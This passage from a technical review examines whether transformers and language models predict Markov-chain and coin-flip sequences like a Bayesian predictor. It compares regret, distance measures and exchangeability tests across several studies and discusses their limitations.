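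At depth 0, both differences are negative, as they should be, but their sizes agree less well. After 32 tokens, using order makes the informed predictor worse by 0.031 bits and the transformers worse by 0.067 and 0.061 bits. At depths 2 and 3, using order helps the informed predictor from the first prediction onward and the transformers, on average, from the second.

### Agreement outside the training prior

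A network can have a low average loss on the training prior and still make large errors on rare sequences, like those that make up the permuted-label test. A network could have learned to combine the two coordinates early in a prompt and then switch to ordinary bigram counts when these predicted better. It might have had almost the same loss on the training source, but it would have done much better on long permuted prompts. The match at depth 4 is evidence that the network did not learn to switch in this way.

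The transformer and the informed predictor can differ on an unfamiliar source. In one test, the transformer trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is given a coin with bias 0.4. The informed predictor converges to a prediction of 0.2, and its regret settles at 0.151 bits. The transformer's regret is lower, at 0.130 bits after 256 tokens, which is about what a constant prediction of 0.212 would give.

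The difference is larger when the bias changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tokens. By then the prompt has about 77 more zeros than ones, and the exact posterior continues to favour 0.2 until later tokens cancel that excess. At 228 tokens the transformer's regret is 0.174 bits lower than the informed predictor's. A network trained on uniformly drawn biases stays within 0.009 bits of its own reference on the same test sequences. A likely explanation is that uniform training covers all proportions of ones and zeros, whereas the two-point prior almost never produces the counts in these tests. Evidently, a network can match the posterior closely on the counts it was trained on and still fail to extend the formula to unfamiliar ones.

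Several features of the study limit how far its results generalise. Feder and Urbanke chose the tests themselves, and two of the four use the same known-encoding product source. Most models have only one or two training runs, and the four-layer results on the hidden encoding differ by almost a factor of two between runs. All the shared-base tests use the same power-law steepness. The sources are synthetic, with at most 64 tokens, and no one has yet replicated the work. The study compares only outputs, so it cannot show how the networks store or combine the evidence.

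### Language models prompted with Markov chains

For language models trained on text, researchers have measured how far the model's predictions are from the true transition row and compared that with the distance for estimates from simple counts. They have no informed predictor to compare the model with, because it has no known prior over Markov chains.

In an early example, *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models sequences of digits from random Markov chains, without instructions, and kept only the probabilities of the allowed digits. On ten chains with four states, the 13-billion-parameter model's predictions approached the true rows of each chain's transition matrix as the prompt grew. Its learning curve resembled that of a bigram estimator, which has the advantage of being designed for order-1 chains.

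The study used the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p(m) q(m)), which distinguishes poorly between smoothing rules. With the counts 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the distance between Laplace's estimate and the raw frequencies is only 0.08, although the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite. The study compares how far the model and the bigram estimator each are from the truth, so similar curves do not show that the two made the same predictions.

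The models did worse with more states. With nine or more, the loss stopped falling much with longer prompts, even for the 70-billion-parameter model. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, each of nine states appears about 110 times, which is enough for a bigram counter to continue improving, so lack of data does not seem to be the reason.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable comparison in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The title refers to the fact that a language model with a finite vocabulary and context window is formally equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the model's possible inputs. This is true however the model makes its predictions, so it does not explain how a model estimates a chain in its prompt. Zekri and colleagues studied that in separate experiments with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, measuring the total variation distance between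 the models' predictions and the true row.

On random three-state chains, Gemma 2B and the relative-frequency estimator performed about equally well. Gemma did better on a 700-state chain, a discretised Brownian motion in which the next number is usually near the current one. Zekri and colleagues conclude that language models can outperform the frequency method, which is close to the best possible in the worst case. In this chain, however, the transition rows for states 300 and 301 are almost the same distribution shifted by one, and the frequency method estimates each row separately. A model that uses the similarity between neighbouring rows can predict well from a state it has never seen, as in the shared-base test. This probably also explains why a small model did well on 700 structured states when much larger ones did poorly on nine random ones. A fairer baseline would smooth the counts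 across neighbouring states.

These models are now several generations old, and later work suggests that the limit of nine states was not general. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested hidden Markov sources with up to 64 states and 64 tokens. When they held entropy constant, the number of states did not affect how quickly the models converged. Random matrices with more states usually have higher entropy, which may explain some of the earlier difficulty, although the models and prompts also differed.

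Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for Bayesian prediction without specifying a prior. They used data whose order does not matter, such as repeated coin flips. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property: its probability for the next item equals its probability for any later item, averaged over what it might generate in between. In experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the property held in some cases over short generated continuations, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

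The test does not apply directly to Markov chains, because the next token and later ones generally have different distributions. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses the corresponding property for chains, Markov exchangeability. For order 1, a Bayesian mixture of chains with a fixed first-token distribution must give the same probability to any two sequences with the same first token and the same transition counts, such as A A B A B B and A B A A B B. Comparing a language model's probabilities for many such pairs would test whether it uses anything beyond those counts, without assuming anything about its prior.

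How much a violation matters depends on its size. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model can break exact exchangeability while its total KL divergence from a Bayesian reference remains small. This is possible because exchangeability is an exact identity, while the KL divergence measures an average loss.

More recent tests with coin flips, which are order-0 sources, had mixed results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires and attributed most deviations to poorly calibrated priors. *BayesBench* (2026) compares models directly with Laplace's rule over 100 flips, shown one per turn. The models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the biases more clearly, but smaller models often stayed too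 close to 1/2 and larger ones were frequently overconfident. In this benchmark, models are prompted to predict the next flip, and their probability of answering "heads" is taken as their estimate. A model that names the likelier side would answer "heads" nearly every time for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the question rather than the model's estimate of the bias.
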